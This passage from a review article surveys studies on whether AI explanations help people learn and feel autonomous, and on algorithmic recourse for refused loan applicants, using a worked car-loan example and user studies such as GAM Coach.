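| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
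| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three forms of help improved people's answers while they had the help, but only the explanation without a recommendation led to significant learning. The effect was small to medium (r = 0.23), and a second sample confirmed it. The explanations were good enough to learn from, because people who read them as feedback after answering, without any AI, scored between 0.32 and 0.35. People who saw a recommendation could apparently answer without thinking about the explanation, while those who had only the explanation had to work out which meal it favoured.

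The evidence is indirect, since no experiment compared the three forms of AI help with one another. In the third experiment, green arrows also pointed at the explanation, but in the other two they pointed at the right answer. The AI never made a mistake, so the experiments don't show whether people would learn false facts from a faulty one. The lender would also have a practical problem, because the shares in a SHAP attribution add up to the model's output, and an officer who sees all of them can work out the recommendation.

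Other research shows why unaided skill is worth measuring. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a field experiment in which nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor had 48% higher practice grades, but did 17% worse than other students in an exam without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a version of the tutor designed to guide students largely avoided this harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people did worse on their own and gave up more often after only 10 to 15 minutes with an AI.

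These experiments tested access to AI rather than explanations, and there is little evidence on how long the effects last. In a study of colonoscopies, doctors working without AI found growths in 28.4% of examinations before their hospitals introduced it and 22.4% afterwards, but other changes over that period may have contributed to the drop. Neither Buçinca and colleagues nor Gajos and Mamykina tested anyone again after the session, so we don't know how long a loan officer would remember what an explanation taught her, or whether she would keep learning. A lender could find out by having its officers judge a few loans without the model every few months.

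### Feeling free

In the exercise experiment, people rated how much they agreed with four statements, including that they had been free to choose the exercises they thought best. Those who saw two options before deciding felt about as autonomous as those without AI. People felt less autonomous when the explanation defended a single option or criticised an answer they had already given. Buçinca and colleagues do not report standardised differences between the groups, but their overall test implies that the kind of support accounted for about 5% of the variation in felt autonomy.

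Making people answer first often reduces overreliance, but it did not here. The researchers suggest that an explanation aimed at a person's own answer is more persuasive.

Among people with AI support, those who felt more autonomous followed less wrong advice (r = −0.15) but were also less accurate (r = −0.15). Both correlations are weak, each accounting for about 2% of the variation, and they probably have the same cause. The AI was right more often than not, so people who followed it less avoided some of its mistakes but missed an even larger number of its right answers. One of the four statements was about whether the AI had strongly influenced them, so people who ignored the AI would almost automatically score as more autonomous. Felt autonomy had no detectable correlation with how much people learned.

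*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite link between autonomy and accuracy. Its 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone and picked one of six actions whenever it got into trouble. For some participants, the AI greyed out all but one, two or four of the actions. It blocked the correct action only in the final round, which always ended in a crash.

People with only one available action were more accurate because they had little chance to make a mistake. They also felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful. On a seven-point scale, they rated their autonomy 0.2 to 0.5 points lower than the other groups did after the first decision, and 0.7 to 1.0 points lower after the fifth. People with two options avoided most of this loss.

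Among people who had a choice, accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher for each extra point of felt autonomy. However, they filled in the questionnaire after learning whether they had saved the drone, and one of its two statements, "I can make decisions about how to prevent crashes independently", is harder to agree with after a crash. Success may therefore have made people feel more autonomous, rather than the other way round. The two experiments also measured different things as autonomy, partly the AI's influence in one and partly being able to prevent crashes in the other.

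The drone experiment did not include explanations, but it shows the danger of judging a system by accuracy alone, because nobody could have corrected the AI if it had greyed out the right action.

### Steps that would reverse a refusal

For someone affected by a decision, autonomy depends on recourse, meaning steps they can take to reverse the decision. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) argues that people have recourse only if they can understand the decision and act on that understanding.

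In an invented example, the refused applicant wants to borrow £12,000 for a car. The model estimates her chance of repaying at 45%, and she needs 60% to be approved. Each extra £1,000 of income raises the estimate by 1 percentage point, and each £1,000 less she borrows raises it by 3. A missed payment in the past year lowers it by 12 points, and starting a new job lowers it by 6 for the first year.

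| Change | New estimate | Can she do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Earn £45,000 in her present job | 60% | Only if her employer raises her pay by half |
| Earn £45,000 in a new job | 54% | Perhaps, but the lender would refuse her again |
| Earn £33,000 and have no missed payment last year | 60% | No, she cannot change the past |
| Borrow £7,000 | 60% | Yes, if a cheaper car would do |

The lender could truthfully tell her that £45,000 would have been enough, then refuse her again if she changed jobs to earn it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes this as a general problem because counterfactual explanations often leave out how one fact affects another and how to make the change.

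Advice can also go out of date. If the lender raised its cut-off to 65% while she was saving to borrow less, £7,000 would no longer be low enough. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) simulated applicants competing over time and found that recourse was reliable only under very specific conditions. One remedy is a signed receipt that guarantees approval to anyone who completes the agreed steps. *GAM Coach* (2023) presents a tool that issues one.

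### Whether people can use the advice

*GAM Coach* asked online workers to pose as refused loan applicants and find a plan that would satisfy them. The tool suggested five plans at a time, and users could rule out changes or say how hard each would be. Of the 41 people in the analysis, 33 chose a plan that reflected their own settings and eight chose a standard plan. Participants typically needed three rounds, or about 15 plans, to find one they were satisfied with.

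Participants' circumstances differed too much for one plan to suit everyone. Six of the chosen plans came from people who had called the loan amount very easy to change, and nine came from people who had called it impossible to change. One person rejected a plan because "My income is fixed". Another did not understand "credit utilization", the share of available credit in use, even after reading the tool's definition. Seven people reported plans that made no sense to them. Under one of these plans, the loan would have been approved if the applicant had asked for $13 more.

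The study probably makes such advice look easier to understand than it is. The researchers excluded nine other participants who got fewer than half of the quiz questions about the tool right. This rule was meant to catch careless answers, but it would also remove people who were confused. The study had no control group, and none of the participants needed a loan.

Other user studies suggest that total change, which computer methods usually try to minimize, is the wrong measure of a plan. In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) studied 362 people and found no link between the size of the change and whether people accepted the plan. People were most willing to act on the smallest changes, but beyond those, size made little difference. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), participants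 had firm limits. One participant could not realistically raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs, and the applicant in the example would need a 50% increase.

According to a research summary in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), people generally find counterfactual explanations more useful for taking action than feature attributions, though a counterfactual that ignores their needs may be worse. These are people's opinions of the advice, and *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) warns that such ratings may not show whether people can carry it out. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) says the results that matter are whether people follow the advice and whether doing so improves their situation. None of the studies described here followed real applicants long enough to measure either.

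### Agency or steering

Supporters argue that explanations give people agency. According to *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency* (Adenuga and Dodge, 2023), people plan an action, carry it out and see what happens, and an explanation can improve the plan. *Why Don't You Do Something About It?* (Mansi and Riedl, 2023) proposes judging explanations by the actions they make possible. Its review of earlier work found only six distinct actions that people could take outside the system, such as contesting a decision or reporting a bias.

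Critics reply that whoever writes the explanation also chooses which actions people consider. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that recourse usually begins after someone else has set the goal. A letter about how to qualify for a car loan does not address whether the applicant would be better off without the debt. It may also lead her to try to change her own situation when she has grounds to appeal the decision.

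Offering recourse can leave some applicants worse off. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (Olckers, 2023) analyses a lender that can accept applicants, refuse them or ask them to complete certain steps first. The steps make applicants more profitable and deter some who are unlikely to repay. The lender therefore has a reason to require these steps even from people it would otherwise have accepted outright.

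The exercise experiment found some evidence of steering. People who rejected the AI's recommendation were more likely to pick a particular alternative if the screen had shown it to them. They picked random alternatives about as often as predicted ones, but in both cases the screen said that many people would choose them. Yet people who saw two options felt freer than those who saw one. Measures of felt autonomy therefore cannot settle the dispute. Adenuga and Dodge note that even controls that do nothing, such as some buttons at pedestrian crossings, can make people feel in charge.

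A better test is whether people's choices follow their own needs or the way the advice is presented. The lender could ask refused applicants how much they need to borrow and what they could change, then send each a letter listing two plans in random order, either of which would lead to approval. One plan would be to borrow less and the other to pay off card debt. If the letter gives people agency, those who need the full amount should mostly choose to pay off debt, whichever plan comes first. If the order steers them, many should choose the first plan even when the other suits them better.

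A year later, the lender could check which applicants completed a plan, which were approved, and whether the result met the need they stated at the start. The check should include people who borrowed elsewhere or decided not to borrow, since either may have been the right choice for them. The lender could also show everyone a refusal from a different lender and ask what they would do. People who learned how such decisions work should find a workable plan more often than similar applicants who received only a standard refusal letter, but those who just followed instructions should do no better.
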